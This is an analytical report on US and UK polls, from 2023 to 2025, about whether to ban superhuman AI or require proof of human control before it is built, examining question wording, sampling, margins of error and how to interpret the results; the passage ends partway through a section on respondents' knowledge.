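# Polling on whether humans should keep final control over superhuman AI

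## What are pollsters asking when they ask about control of superhuman AI?

Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is AI that clearly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Since 2023, pollsters in the United States and Britain have asked the public whether anyone should build it, on what conditions, and how much it should be free to do on its own. The underlying issue is final control, meaning the standing power of humans to decide what AI may do, to overrule it and to shut it down. A poll can measure whether people want to keep final control, but whether they could keep it over a system more capable than themselves is a technical problem that polling can't settle.

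Pollsters are asking about a hypothetical system. Perrigo (2025) noted in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* that AI able to match or outdo humans at most tasks did not yet exist, although OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all explicitly aimed to create it. AI has become far more capable since he wrote that in February 2025, but respondents have still never used a superhuman system, so they have to imagine one from the pollster's words and what they remember from the news and films.

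So the pollster's description matters a good deal. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the survey of 2,000 US adults that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released with its public statement against superintelligence, gives a very full one. Respondents read about expert-level AI, the survey's term for autonomous AI that performs as well as skilled human experts across many tasks. They then read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", with examples such as outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing better AI. They also read that many researchers think moving from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, and that people disagree about whether to do it.

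Other pollsters give respondents much less detail. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, asked 1,099 US adults when they expected "superintelligence" and left the word undefined because they wanted reactions to the bare term. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, polled Britons about "smarter-than-human" AI. That phrase is looser than the definition above, since in ordinary speech it includes a system slightly cleverer than the average person, which would be nowhere near superhuman AI. Some loss of precision is hard to avoid. In a note to its *Poll shows voters oppose open sourcing AI models*, the AI Policy Institute explained that it simplified the question because most respondents probably did not know what a model's "weights" are (the numbers a model learns in training).

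People will also answer questions about things they know nothing about. In a 2022 Ipsos poll, 12% of respondents said they knew a great deal or a fair amount about a political candidate whom Ipsos had made up, according to *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025). Pauketat and colleagues included invented names such as "Talos Systems" among the real AI companies in their survey to detect the same habit. A "don't know" option gives such people an alternative to guessing, but only 11% of the questions in the database of AI surveys that Dreksler and colleagues examined have one.

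### Three kinds of question

Some questions are about whether AI that surpasses humans should be built at all, rather than how to control it once it exists. Pauketat and colleagues, for example, asked people whether they agreed with the statement "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans." Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work.

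People can agree with that statement whether they want a permanent prohibition on building superhuman AI or a conditional one, which would last until developers meet a stated test, such as proof of control. The word "banning" covers both, because governments can lift bans. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which FLI organised, takes the conditional position, so a person could sign it and still hope to see superhuman AI built. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, its signatories want the prohibition to stay until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly backs it.

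Pollsters also ask whether an AI, once built, may act without human approval. Bryson Gillette asked about this indirectly. It included "Systems improving without human permission" in a list of risks of expert-level AI and had respondents rate how good a reason each risk was not to develop the technology. The ratings measure how heavily people weigh the danger, but not whether they would ever let an AI act without permission, or which acts they have in mind. For example, someone might let an AI book a train without asking but refuse to let it redesign itself.

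Pollsters also ask whether developers should be allowed to build superhuman AI only after someone has shown that humans can control it. Bryson Gillette offered respondents the position that it should be "developed only after confirming it can be controlled and made safe". This is a conditional prohibition that states the test but not who would do the confirming or how sure they would need to be. Respondents could instead say that superhuman AI should never be developed, or that development should go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. These options distinguish supporters of a permanent prohibition from supporters of a conditional one, which a plain question about a ban does not do.

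### Rules for now, and the last word later

Some pollsters ask about present rules, meaning what governments should require of AI companies today. The AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reports a September 2023 survey that asked voters whether AI companies should be liable for harm their technology causes, and whether the government should create an organisation to audit AI. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) cover a licensing regime and compulsory testing of AI models by the AI Safety Institute, a British government body. People can answer these questions without holding any view on superhuman AI, so support for such rules doesn't show that the public has a settled opinion on long-term control of AI.

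A preference about a lasting arrangement concerns who has the final say once AI is more capable than people. Another statement in the survey by Pauketat and colleagues, "Robots/AIs should be subservient to humans", comes fairly close to measuring this, since it has no end date and does not mention companies or regulators. But it isn't specific to superhuman AI. The researchers told respondents that "robots/AIs" meant intelligent entities that may exist now or in the future, so a person thinking of a warehouse robot and a person thinking of a superintelligence could give the same answer for unrelated reasons.

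A person can hold either preference without the other. One person may want strict licensing now because they expect careful development to produce an AI that deserves to make the big decisions later. Another may want humans to stay in charge permanently but oppose licensing because they distrust the regulator. A pollster who measures only support for licensing can't tell whether respondents want humans to keep final control.

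A single question can also easily combine both. In the option of developing superhuman AI "only after confirming it can be controlled and made safe", the first part describes a rule for the present, under which developers wait until they pass a check. The words "can be controlled" describe a future in which humans still govern a superhuman AI. Respondents may pick this option because they want the check, because they want the control, or because it looks like the moderate answer.

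Whatever their reason for choosing this option, respondents haven't said whether humans should keep final control in the long run. Humans might be able to control an AI on the day it is tested but not keep final control over it for the next century. Some people who pick this option might be content to hand over decisions gradually once the system had proved itself. "Made safe" adds another idea, since an AI could in principle be safe without being controllable (if it were reliably benevolent), or controllable without being safe (if the wrong people controlled it). Dreksler and colleagues warn that when an AI survey question combines several ideas like this, it is hard to know which one the respondent was reacting to.

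### How to read a poll

Pollsters try to learn what a whole population thinks from one or two thousand people. The classic method is a random sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of being selected. This is slow and expensive, and only 18% of the AI opinion surveys in the database that Dreksler and colleagues examined did it. A common alternative, which Pauketat and colleagues used, is an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to answer online surveys. Panel members may differ from everyone else in ways that are hard to see, and some of them answer carelessly. Dreksler and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that between 4% and 7% of respondents from online opt-in sources gave bogus answers, which tended to be positive.

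Pollsters then weight the answers, counting people from under-represented groups more heavily until the sample matches the census on traits such as age, education and region. Weighting corrects only for traits the pollster has measured, so if people who join panels are more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, these weights won't correct for that difference.

The margin of error is the range within which chance alone could move a poll's figure, usually stated at 95% confidence. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p give some answer, it is:

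1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin is widest when p is 50%, where a sample of 1,000 people gives a margin of about 3.1 percentage points. Doubling the sample to 2,000 only reduces it to 2.2. Weighting widens the margin because a few heavily weighted people stand for many. Statisticians measure this with a design effect, and dividing the sample size by it gives the effective sample size. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) surveyed 500 American users of large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and reported a design effect of 1.37. Its effective sample was therefore about 365 people, for which the formula gives the center's published margin of 5.1 points. Bryson Gillette also weighted its sample, but its published margin of 2.2 points is what the formula gives for 2,000 people, so it includes almost no allowance for the weighting. In any poll, subgroups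 such as voters of one party have wider margins than the full sample.

The margin of error calculation assumes that participants were chosen at random, so it is much less justified for an opt-in panel. It also doesn't cover errors caused by question wording, which can easily be larger than two or three points.

The format of a question matters as well. A forced choice makes the respondent pick between two stated positions. The AI Policy Institute used one in its September 2023 survey when it asked voters to choose between keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors and providing its benefits to everyone. An agree/disagree question presents a single statement, which leaves it open to acquiescence, the tendency of respondents to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them. The survey by Pauketat and colleagues could be used to check for this, because it includes both "I support government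 regulation that slows down AI development" and the same sentence with "oppose" in place of "support". Suppose that everyone answered both, and that 60% agreed with the first and 50% with the second (these numbers are invented). Then at least 10% agreed with both, and they cannot have meant both answers. A forced choice avoids this problem, but it makes people with a third view pick one of the two positions offered.

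Toplines are the published document that gives a poll's exact questions and overall percentages. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a typical set, with the sample, dates and margin of error at the top and then each question with the share for every answer. Toplines are worth reading because headlines leave things out. Dreksler and colleagues give the example of a British government survey in which 28% of adults thought AI had more risks than benefits, 14% thought the reverse, and 43% saw risks and benefits as equal. A headline that reported only the two-to-one ratio of pessimists to optimists would leave out the largest group. It also helps to check whom a percentage counts. Pauketat and colleagues calculate agreement only among respondents who had an opinion, which makes the figure higher than it would be among everyone they asked.

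### Who commissions the polls

Three of the main commissioning bodies campaign on AI risk. The AI Policy Institute, an American think tank founded by Daniel Colson, says it wants to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and to press lawmakers to act. The research group AI Impacts classes it as a "pro-caution advocacy organization". ControlAI says it champions the measures in its British poll. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014, works to steer technology away from extreme large-scale risks. It published its 2025 poll at the same time as *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, so it was campaigning on the issue it had polled.

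The Sentience Institute, the research group where Pauketat and colleagues work, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which tracks how people see AIs socially and morally, including whether they think AIs deserve moral consideration. The institute's researchers worry that constant talk of AI as a threat could make people less willing to grant AIs that consideration.

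Independent pollsters such as the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) and the Imagining the Digital Future Center ask about AI without campaigning on its risks. YouGov is also independent when it runs its own surveys, as it did in March 2025. But it also runs polls for paying clients, which have included the AI Policy Institute and ControlAI, so YouGov may not have chosen the questions in a poll that carries its name.

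## Do people want AI smarter than humans to be prevented?

Pollsters asked this question fairly directly in three surveys before autumn 2025, two in the United States and one in Britain. Support for stopping AI that surpasses humans was 63%, 63% and 60%. The close match is partly a coincidence, because the pollsters proposed different things and counted different people.

### Regulation that aims to prevent superintelligence

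YouGov surveyed 1,118 American voters online for the AI Policy Institute from 2 to 6 September 2023, with a published margin of error of 3.2 points. According to Vox, which had the results first, 63% of the voters said that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports that 16% disagreed and 21% did not know, so about 80% of those who took a side favoured prevention.

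Vox and PC Gamer both describe the proposal as regulation to "actively prevent" superintelligence, but PC Gamer also quotes a description of the question as being about "whether regulation should have the goal of delaying super intelligence". A voter who would be happy to see superintelligence in 2060 but not in 2030 would support delaying it and might not support preventing it. PC Gamer's headline is stronger than either version. It says Americans want to stop superintelligence "from ever being achieved", but the word "ever" is not in the statement the article reports. The 63% clearly wanted regulators to work against superintelligence, but some of them may have wanted only to delay it.

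Voters also leaned towards caution on other questions in the same survey, though how strongly depends on whether they could decline to choose. The AI Policy Institute reported that voters thought, by 71% to 29%, that AI's potential risks outweighed its benefits and that it was better to be careful. Those shares add up to 100%, so voters probably had no "don't know" option. When the institute asked whether to concentrate on powerful but unknown threats or on weaker, known threats, 46% chose the unknown ones, 22% chose the known ones, and about a third chose neither.

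### The argument about China

Vox reports that a majority of voters rejected the usual objection to prevention in all five questions the AI Policy Institute asked about it. The objection is that if American companies stop, Chinese ones will get there first. In the one question for which Vox gives figures, 67% said that the US should restrict how powerful AI models can become even though this risks American companies falling behind China, and 14% disagreed.

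Daniel Colson, director of the AI Policy Institute, said when he released the results that voters were concerned about AI's advance "but not about the U.S falling behind China". This probably goes too far. In the same survey, 73% wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing (computing power that firms rent over the internet), while 9% wanted to leave it open. People who want that restriction presumably care how far China gets. They could consistently want limits on AI at home and obstacles to it abroad if they would rather nobody had very powerful AI.

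The question that Vox reports also describes a fairly mild version of the threat, since falling behind could just mean that American companies sell fewer chatbots. Supporters of racing worry about a worse outcome, in which the Chinese government has a superintelligence and the US has none. Some of the 67% might change their minds if they were asked about that outcome. TIME later reported another poll in which a large majority of voters doubted that the US should race ahead without domestic regulation to compete with China. This makes the 2023 result look less like a fluke, although in the later poll the alternative to racing was regulation rather than prevention.

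### Banning smarter-than-human AI

The other American figure comes from the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports on three waves with 3,500 respondents in total. The main survey ran in November and December 2021 with 1,232 US adults, and again in April and May 2023 with 1,169. A supplement ran from May to July 2023 with 1,099 respondents and asked different questions, more of them about the risks of AI.

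The researchers recruited people from several commercial panels, matched each sample to the census, and weighted the answers. They removed anyone who failed an attention check partway through, and nobody could take part in more than one wave. They also preregistered each wave by recording their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

Respondents rated a series of statements on a six-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", or chose "no opinion". Of those with an opinion, 62.9% agreed that they supported "banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans". The scale has no neutral point, so the other 37.1% disagreed. A worldwide ban on any data centre big enough to train smarter-than-human AI had 64.4% support. Support was therefore no lower when the proposed ban was worldwide and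 named something physical to prohibit.

The AI Policy Institute's 63% is not directly comparable with Pauketat and colleagues' 63%, because the institute included the 21% who did not know in its total, whereas Pauketat and colleagues left out people without an opinion. Without the people who did not know, the institute's figure would be about 80%, so the two American surveys differ by some 17 points, even though they took place within a few months of each other. The institute surveyed voters rather than all adults, which may explain a little of the gap. The wording may explain more, since it is easier to agree that regulation should "aim" to prevent something than to support a ban on it.

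Of the five bans in the AIMS supplement, the ban on smarter-than-human AI had the least support, at 62.9%. Anthis and colleagues found that 69.5% would ban the development of sentient AI, defined as AI that can have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering, while 71.1% would ban AI-enhanced humans and 72.3% would ban robot-human hybrids. The researchers did not define the last two, and the Sentience Institute presumes that people pictured futuristic cases rather than hearing aids and prosthetic limbs. It suggests that the answers might reflect a general feeling that all advanced AI is risky, or a preference for keeping things as they are. If so, some of those who supported the ban on smarter-than-human AI were expressing unease about strange technology and would have supported almost any ban on the list.

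Some of the support may also come from acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of what it says. On government regulation that slows AI down, 71% agreed with the statement in favour and 37% with the statement against, so at least about 8% of the people with an opinion must have agreed with both. None of the statements about bans had an opposing version, so support for them could be inflated in a similar way.

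The arguments respondents read beforehand seem to have mattered less. The researchers asked twice about a six-month pause on some AI development, and support was 69.1% after quotes from the pause's supporters and 65.9% after quotes from its critics.

### Did support grow between 2021 and 2023?

AIMS can't show a trend in support for banning smarter-than-human AI, because the researchers asked about it only in the 2023 supplement. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the two main surveys, but comparing them can't show whether its release changed support for such a ban. Readers of the paper's abstract could easily miss this, because it says that people became more opposed to building digital minds and then gives the 63% who supported banning smarter-than-human AI alongside the figure for sentient AI.

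Three bans appeared in both main surveys, covering sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids. Anthis and colleagues report a rise only in support for banning sentient AI, from 57.7% in 2021 to 61.5% in 2023, and even that rise is doubtful. On its own, it is just statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.046), but the researchers tested changes in many questions, and a few such tests will pass by chance. After they adjusted for this, the value was 0.1005, just above their cutoff of 0.1.

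The 69.5% support for banning sentient AI comes from the supplement, so comparing it with the 57.7% from 2021 would exaggerate the change. The same statement got 61.5% in the 2023 main survey, a few weeks before the supplement. Chance alone would rarely produce an eight-point gap between samples of this size. The researchers point out that the supplement had more questions on risks to humans, and support for each of the other two bans was also about five points higher there. If the surrounding questions caused the gap, they raised support about twice as much as it rose in the 17 months between the main surveys, a period that included ChatGPT's release. The 62.9% support for banning smarter-than-human AI also comes from the supplement, and it might have been lower in a survey with fewer questions about risk.

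The level of support is better established than the change in support. Before the first wave, the researchers asked people from an online forecasting platform to predict the results. The median forecaster expected 24.4% to support a ban on sentient AI, but 57.7% did.

### How soon people expected it

Respondents in the supplement also guessed how many years it would take to create various kinds of AI. Excluding answers of "never", the median guess was two years for artificial general intelligence and five for both human-level AI and superintelligence. Half of the people who expected superintelligence at all therefore expected it by about 2028.

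The Sentience Institute compared the respondents' guesses with those on Metaculus, a forecasting website, where the community expected artificial general intelligence later. Its estimate in December 2023 was August 2032. However, Metaculus uses a detailed definition of the term, while the survey gave none. Respondents also expected artificial general intelligence three years before human-level AI, even though the usual meaning of the first includes the second. Many of them probably had only a rough idea of what the terms meant.

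Even so, the guesses suggest that people weren't treating the ban as a question about the distant future. In July 2023, 54% of voters in an earlier AI Policy Institute poll similarly expected artificial general intelligence to arrive within five years, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the group last updated in January 2024. Someone with no objection to superhuman AI as such could reasonably support a ban now if they think it will arrive in five years and that society needs thirty to prepare.

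### Prohibition and haste in Britain

YouGov surveyed 2,344 UK adults online for ControlAI on 16 and 17 January 2025 and weighted the results to represent the adult population. ControlAI reports that 60% supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans, and that 73% favoured "halting the quick development of superintelligence". YouGov also asked about bans on AI that could escape its environment or improve itself.

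Neither ControlAI's summary nor Perrigo's report on the poll gives the shares who were opposed or unsure, so the 60% support for the prohibition does not show how divided Britons were. If 15% opposed it and 25% did not know, opinion would be about as lopsided as among American voters in 2023. If 35% opposed it and 5% did not know, the country would be divided, though with a clear majority in favour.

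If everyone in the sample answered both questions, the gap between the two figures means that at least 13% of Britons wanted to halt the quick development of superintelligence but did not support a prohibition on smarter-than-human AI. These people apparently objected to the speed. Their true share could be larger, because some others may have backed the prohibition but not the halt. The word "quick" also makes the 73% hard to interpret, because people who want superintelligence developed slowly and people who want it never developed can both support halting its quick development.

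Dupont (2023) reports on two earlier surveys of UK adults by the polling firm Public First, which questioned 2,012 people from 2 to 8 August 2023 and 2,003 from 5 to 7 September. The results he gives show whether Britons took the idea of superintelligence seriously, though none is about banning it. In one poll, 65% thought that an AI much more intelligent than a human was possible, compared with 17% for a time machine. In a separate poll, 70% thought that AI at least as intelligent as a human would be dangerous if it arrived in the next few decades.

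In Public First's 2023 poll in Britain, 53% wanted strict regulation of AI even if it slowed down the benefits, and 3% wanted no new regulation. But only 4% chose regulating new technologies such as AI as one of the three issues on which politicians should do more, while 50% chose health service waiting lists. Dupont thinks alarm could rise very quickly as the dangers become more concrete.

### What people would ban

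Responses depend heavily on what a pollster proposes to stop. In March 2023, Public First asked 2,052 Americans about "banning new research into AI", and 24% called it a good idea and 48% a bad one, according to AI Impacts. The group's overview of that year's polling, *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), concludes that most people support a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI. So the majorities for banning smarter-than-human AI must include many people who wouldn't ban AI as a whole.

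Whether the pollster proposes a ban also matters. In a 2018 survey by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, 31% of Americans supported developing machines that could do almost all economically relevant work better than the median human, and 27% opposed it. The rest, over two-fifths, did neither. The survey is old, and such machines would be well short of superhuman AI, but the result suggests that many people had no firm view on the technology until someone offered them a policy. In a later American poll by Public First, 23% thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, and 44% said they hadn't known that leading AI companies were trying to.

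Support also tends to shrink as a proposal gets more drastic. The British figures fall from 73% for halting hasty development to 60% for prohibition, and the AIMS figures fall from 71% for regulation that slows AI down to 63% for a ban on smarter-than-human AI. In the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, 83% of 1,053 respondents chose slower AI progress over faster when those were the only options. But 50% agreed that it would be good if progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", while 33% disagreed and 17% were not sure.

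### How long a ban would last

The table sets out the main proposals. The AIMS percentages leave out people with no opinion, so the shares against are simply what remains.

| Survey | Dates and sample | Proposal | For | Against | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 2–6 September 2023, 1,118 US voters | Regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
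| AIMS supplement | May–July 2023, 1,099 US adults | Ban artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans | 62.9% | 37.1% | Left out |
| AIMS supplement | May–July 2023, 1,099 US adults | Global ban on data centres large enough to train smarter-than-human AI | 64.4% | 35.6% | Left out |
| AIMS supplement | May–July 2023, 1,099 US adults | Global ban on developing sentience in AI | 69.5% | 30.5% | Left out |
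| ControlAI | 16–17 January 2025, 2,344 UK adults | Prohibit AI that could become smarter than humans | 60% | Not given | Not given |

"Aim to prevent", "ban" and "prohibit" are close in meaning, but "aim to prevent" is the weakest. Regulators could pursue that aim through licences and inspections and still fail, whereas a ban or prohibition makes something illegal. None of these proposals has an end date or a condition for lifting the restriction.

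These polls don't show how many of the 60% who support a ban want it to be permanent. It could be nearly all of them or very few. One supporter might think humans should always be the most capable beings on Earth. Another might want the ban lifted as soon as researchers could prove that a superhuman AI was controllable. A third might distrust today's AI companies but be content for an elected government to build it. All three would support the same law now, and they would disagree only once someone claimed to have met one of their conditions.

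The AIMS question doesn't say whether the ban could be lifted, so some of the 37% who opposed it may support a conditional prohibition. Someone who wants developers to wait for a proof of control, for example, might have said no because "ban" sounds final.

The people behind the polls didn't take support for prevention to mean support for a permanent ban. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, told Perrigo that nobody should pursue superintelligent systems "until we know how to prove that they're safe". Pauketat and colleagues took their results as a whole to suggest that people want development slowed but not stopped, even though most respondents with an opinion supported a ban. They based this partly on the excitement, awe and trust that respondents also expressed. It is a plausible guess, but the survey's statements about bans can't confirm it.

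Another AIMS result suggests that proof of control would not satisfy everyone. In the supplement, Anthis and colleagues report that 57.2% agreed that "Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems". This and the 62.9% who supported a ban add up to 120%, so roughly a fifth or more of the people with opinions agreed with both. Some were probably just agreeing with whatever they read, and others may have thought "powerful" AI could be less than smarter than human. But the rest must have had some other reason to ban a technology they already expected humans to control, such as fear for their jobs or of what the people in control would do.

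A ban that ends when a condition is met can also be hard to distinguish from regulation. Dupont compares a proposal for an international regulator with strict safety standards for advanced AI to a proposal for a global ban until developers can show that their systems are safe. He notes that the two might be equivalent if the standards were strict enough. Under either, nobody could build superhuman AI without first passing a safety test, and how much control humans kept afterwards would depend on what the test required.

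## What did the poll released with the 2025 superintelligence statement find?

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence under a paragraph of context. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that stays in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable, and until the public strongly supports building it. The earlier polls had not described a ban with conditions for lifting it. The context paragraph describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to the usual definition.

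The sentence doesn't specify who would impose the prohibition or how to judge whether a consensus is broad enough or public support strong enough. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes an argument about this between the policy analyst Dean Ball and some of the Statement's supporters. Ball thought that any concrete version of the policy would be much less pleasant to sign. He also said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He was worried about waiting until someone had proved it safe, because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under that rule. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who had assumed the drafters included that condition to win over people like Ball.

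Unlike a permanent prohibition, a conditional one can be lifted, but only if someone does the research that would satisfy the condition. Some of that research might involve building systems close to the forbidden ones. The condition may also be impossible to meet if people take "proof" literally. thezvi, who signed the Statement, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

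People who seem to want different long-term outcomes signed the 2025 superintelligence statement. In the Future of Life Institute's press release, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio talks about what scientists must work out "to safely advance toward superintelligence". Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, calls creating superintelligent machines immoral and completely unnecessary, and proving that humans could control them wouldn't obviously answer that objection. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, says the proposal is not a ban "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

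The Statement has gathered 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Almost 65,000 arrived in the first weeks, according to *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The total can't show what share of the public agrees, because people choose whether to sign a petition. FLI used its poll for that purpose. Its press release cites the poll as evidence on the Statement's second condition, public buy-in, which it says superintelligence "sorely lacks, according to a new poll".

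### What respondents read first

Bryson Gillette, an American public affairs firm, ran the poll online from 29 September to 5 October 2025. It recruited the 2,000 respondents by text message and from a panel.

Respondents first read a description of expert-level AI. Its examples included running a scientific research project from start to finish without human guidance, diagnosing illness as well as a specialist doctor, carrying out a company's business plan over several years, and teaching university courses. The description named Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as companies working on such systems. Respondents then rated seven possible benefits as reasons to develop expert-level AI and six risks as reasons not to.

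They then did the same for superhuman AI, with six benefits and six risks. The description of superhuman AI included making discoveries far beyond the reach of human researchers, answering mathematical and philosophical questions that people have failed to answer for centuries, and running global shipping better than human-led institutions do. It also included Meta's and OpenAI's stated intention to build such AI.

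Both descriptions end by noting that the technology is controversial and briefly giving each side's view. For expert-level AI, proponents expect "many benefits" and critics warn of "significant risks". For superhuman AI, the phrases are "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". The descriptions are reasonably balanced, except that respondents were told superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or weeks, but not that some researchers doubt this.

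Bryson Gillette reports that few respondents thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, although they had just read that many researchers expected it to. This is some evidence that respondents weren't simply repeating the pollster's descriptions.

The ratings could still have influenced later answers. In the published report, the question about whether to build superhuman AI comes after the ratings and after questions on timelines and governance. If respondents saw the questions in that order, they had already considered 25 arguments before giving an overall view. Bryson Gillette doesn't report a comparison group that answered without the reading, so the size of any effect is unknown. The share opposed to building superhuman AI now was about the same as the share supporting prevention or a ban in the 2023 American surveys, which gave people much less to read. That makes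 it less likely that the reading created the opposition, though the questions were too different for a proper test.

### How opinion divided

Bryson Gillette sorts respondents by whether they are "bought in" to continued development under current conditions. The firm counts people who chose normal or fastest development as bought in, and people who chose a permanent or conditional prohibition as not bought in. It calls the group in between "ambiguous".

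| Position | Superhuman AI | Expert-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% | 17% |
| Develop it only after confirming it can be controlled and made safe | 34% | 40% |
| "Ambiguous" | 16% | 22% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | 11% | 12% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |
| Everyone else, presumably unsure | 4% | 4% |

Some of these figures come from subtraction. Bryson Gillette reports that 64% were not convinced about superhuman AI and that 30% chose "never", which leaves 34% for the conditional option. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the survey, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), gives the 5% figure, which leaves 11% and 12% for normal business processes. Rounding could put any derived figure off by a point.

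The survey roughly indicates how many opponents of superhuman AI want to stop it permanently, which the ban polls did not measure. When respondents could choose a conditional prohibition instead of a permanent one, the opponents divided almost evenly, with slightly more choosing the conditional one. Supporters of bans in 2023 may have divided differently, but reading a 60% majority for a ban as 60% support for a permanent one probably overestimates that support by a factor of about two.

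People who want to prohibit superhuman AI and people who want to build it can both truthfully cite a majority from the same column of the table. In that column, 64% of Americans are against building it now, counting the 30% who said never and the 34% who want confirmation first. About two-thirds (66%) do not rule it out forever, counting the same 34%, the 16% who were ambiguous and the 16% who were bought in.

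The first headline is better for questions about what governments should allow this year, and the second is better for questions about the long run. But the second is easier to misuse, because people who oppose building superhuman AI until control is confirmed have not said that they would welcome it afterwards.

Neither the text of Bryson Gillette's report nor FLI's summary gives the wording of the ambiguous option that 16% chose. It presumably falls between waiting for confirmation and leaving companies to their normal processes, perhaps building superhuman AI with safeguards along the way. If so, many of these people may want considerable caution, and a different pollster might have counted them on the cautious side. The missing wording matters even more for expert-level AI, where 22% chose this option.

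Bryson Gillette's executive summary also misstates the share of respondents who support expert-level AI, putting it at just under one in ten, while the firm's tables give 17%. The 17% is more likely to be right because it leaves about 4% unsure, the same as for superhuman AI. A figure below 10% would leave at least 11% unaccounted for.

### Superhuman AI compared with expert-level AI

The share of people happy with current development was almost the same for the two technologies (17% and 16%). For superhuman AI, the share who said "never" was 13 points higher, and the conditional and ambiguous shares were each 6 points lower. On net, people who weren't in the group happy with current development were more likely to reject the more powerful technology outright, though some individuals may have moved the other way.

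Most of the people against building superhuman AI now were also against building expert-level AI now. According to Bryson Gillette, only 18% of those not bought in to superhuman AI were ambiguous about expert-level AI or bought in to it. This group, about 12% of all adults, objected specifically to the step from expert-level to superhuman AI. Roughly half of adults were cautious about both.

This makes it harder to interpret the 64% as a view about superhuman AI in particular. Many signatories of the Statement want useful AI tools but not superintelligence. Most of the cautious respondents seem to be cautious even about AI that can work on its own only as well as a skilled human expert. They might be cautious about less capable AI too, but Bryson Gillette didn't ask this question about it.

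### Reasons for and against

Respondents rated how good a reason each risk was not to develop superhuman AI, from very good to very bad. Bryson Gillette reports that 66% rated AI systems becoming impossible to control as a "very good" or "somewhat good" reason, and the same share said so of the potential extinction of humanity. The combined figure was 65% for both the replacement of human decision-making and the concentration of power in whoever creates the technology, 64% for systems improving beyond human intervention, and 61% for the transformation of human society and values. According to Transformer, more than half of respondents called loss of control and extinction "very good" reasons.

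Three of these six risks concern final control fairly directly. People rated "replace human decision-making" about as highly as extinction, but this doesn't show that they care about humans staying in charge for its own sake, because the ratings for all six risks are too similar. They are within 5 points of each other, even though one risk is the death of everyone and another is a change in society's values. Many respondents probably decided that risks in general were a good reason to hold back and then gave every item much the same rating. FLI's claim that "replacement" and "extinction" were the top reasons against development rests on differences of only a point or two.

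Another oddity in the ratings is that 23% called extinction a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI, more than the 16% who supported developing it. A few people may think extinction is too far-fetched to justify holding back, but others could easily have misread the scale. A respondent in a hurry might click "very bad" to express alarm about extinction. If so, the ratings understate how seriously people take the risk.

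The benefits got more varied ratings. Of those polled, 67% rated solving all major scientific challenges as a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% said the same of creating abundance. The figures were 59% for competing with other countries, 58% for ending disease, ageing and death, 56% for space exploration, and 53% for expanding human capabilities and consciousness. At least 33% must have accepted arguments on both sides, since 67% rated the scientific benefit as a good reason to build superhuman AI and 66% rated extinction as a good reason not to.

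Respondents rated the risks of expert-level AI only slightly lower than those of superhuman AI, at between 59% and 64%. They often rated its benefits much higher, at 83% for curing diseases, 75% for wider access to education and healthcare, and 70% for economic growth. People may be more willing to say "never" to superhuman AI partly because they can't see what they would need it for.

However, Bryson Gillette chose different benefits for the two lists. Nearly everyone wants to cure diseases, but ending death and expanding human consciousness are strange ideas that some people dislike (22% thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a bad reason to develop superhuman AI). A list for superhuman AI that included plain "curing diseases" might have scored much better. Competing with other countries is the only benefit worded the same way on both lists, and its ratings were almost identical,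 at 60% and 59%.

### Knowledge and caution

Bryson Gillette also tested what respondents knew about current AI. It asked when AI would be able to do various things, with answers from "already can" to "never", and scored people out of 16. The 24% of respondents who got at least 12 right formed the high group, and the 15% who got 7 or fewer right formed the low group.

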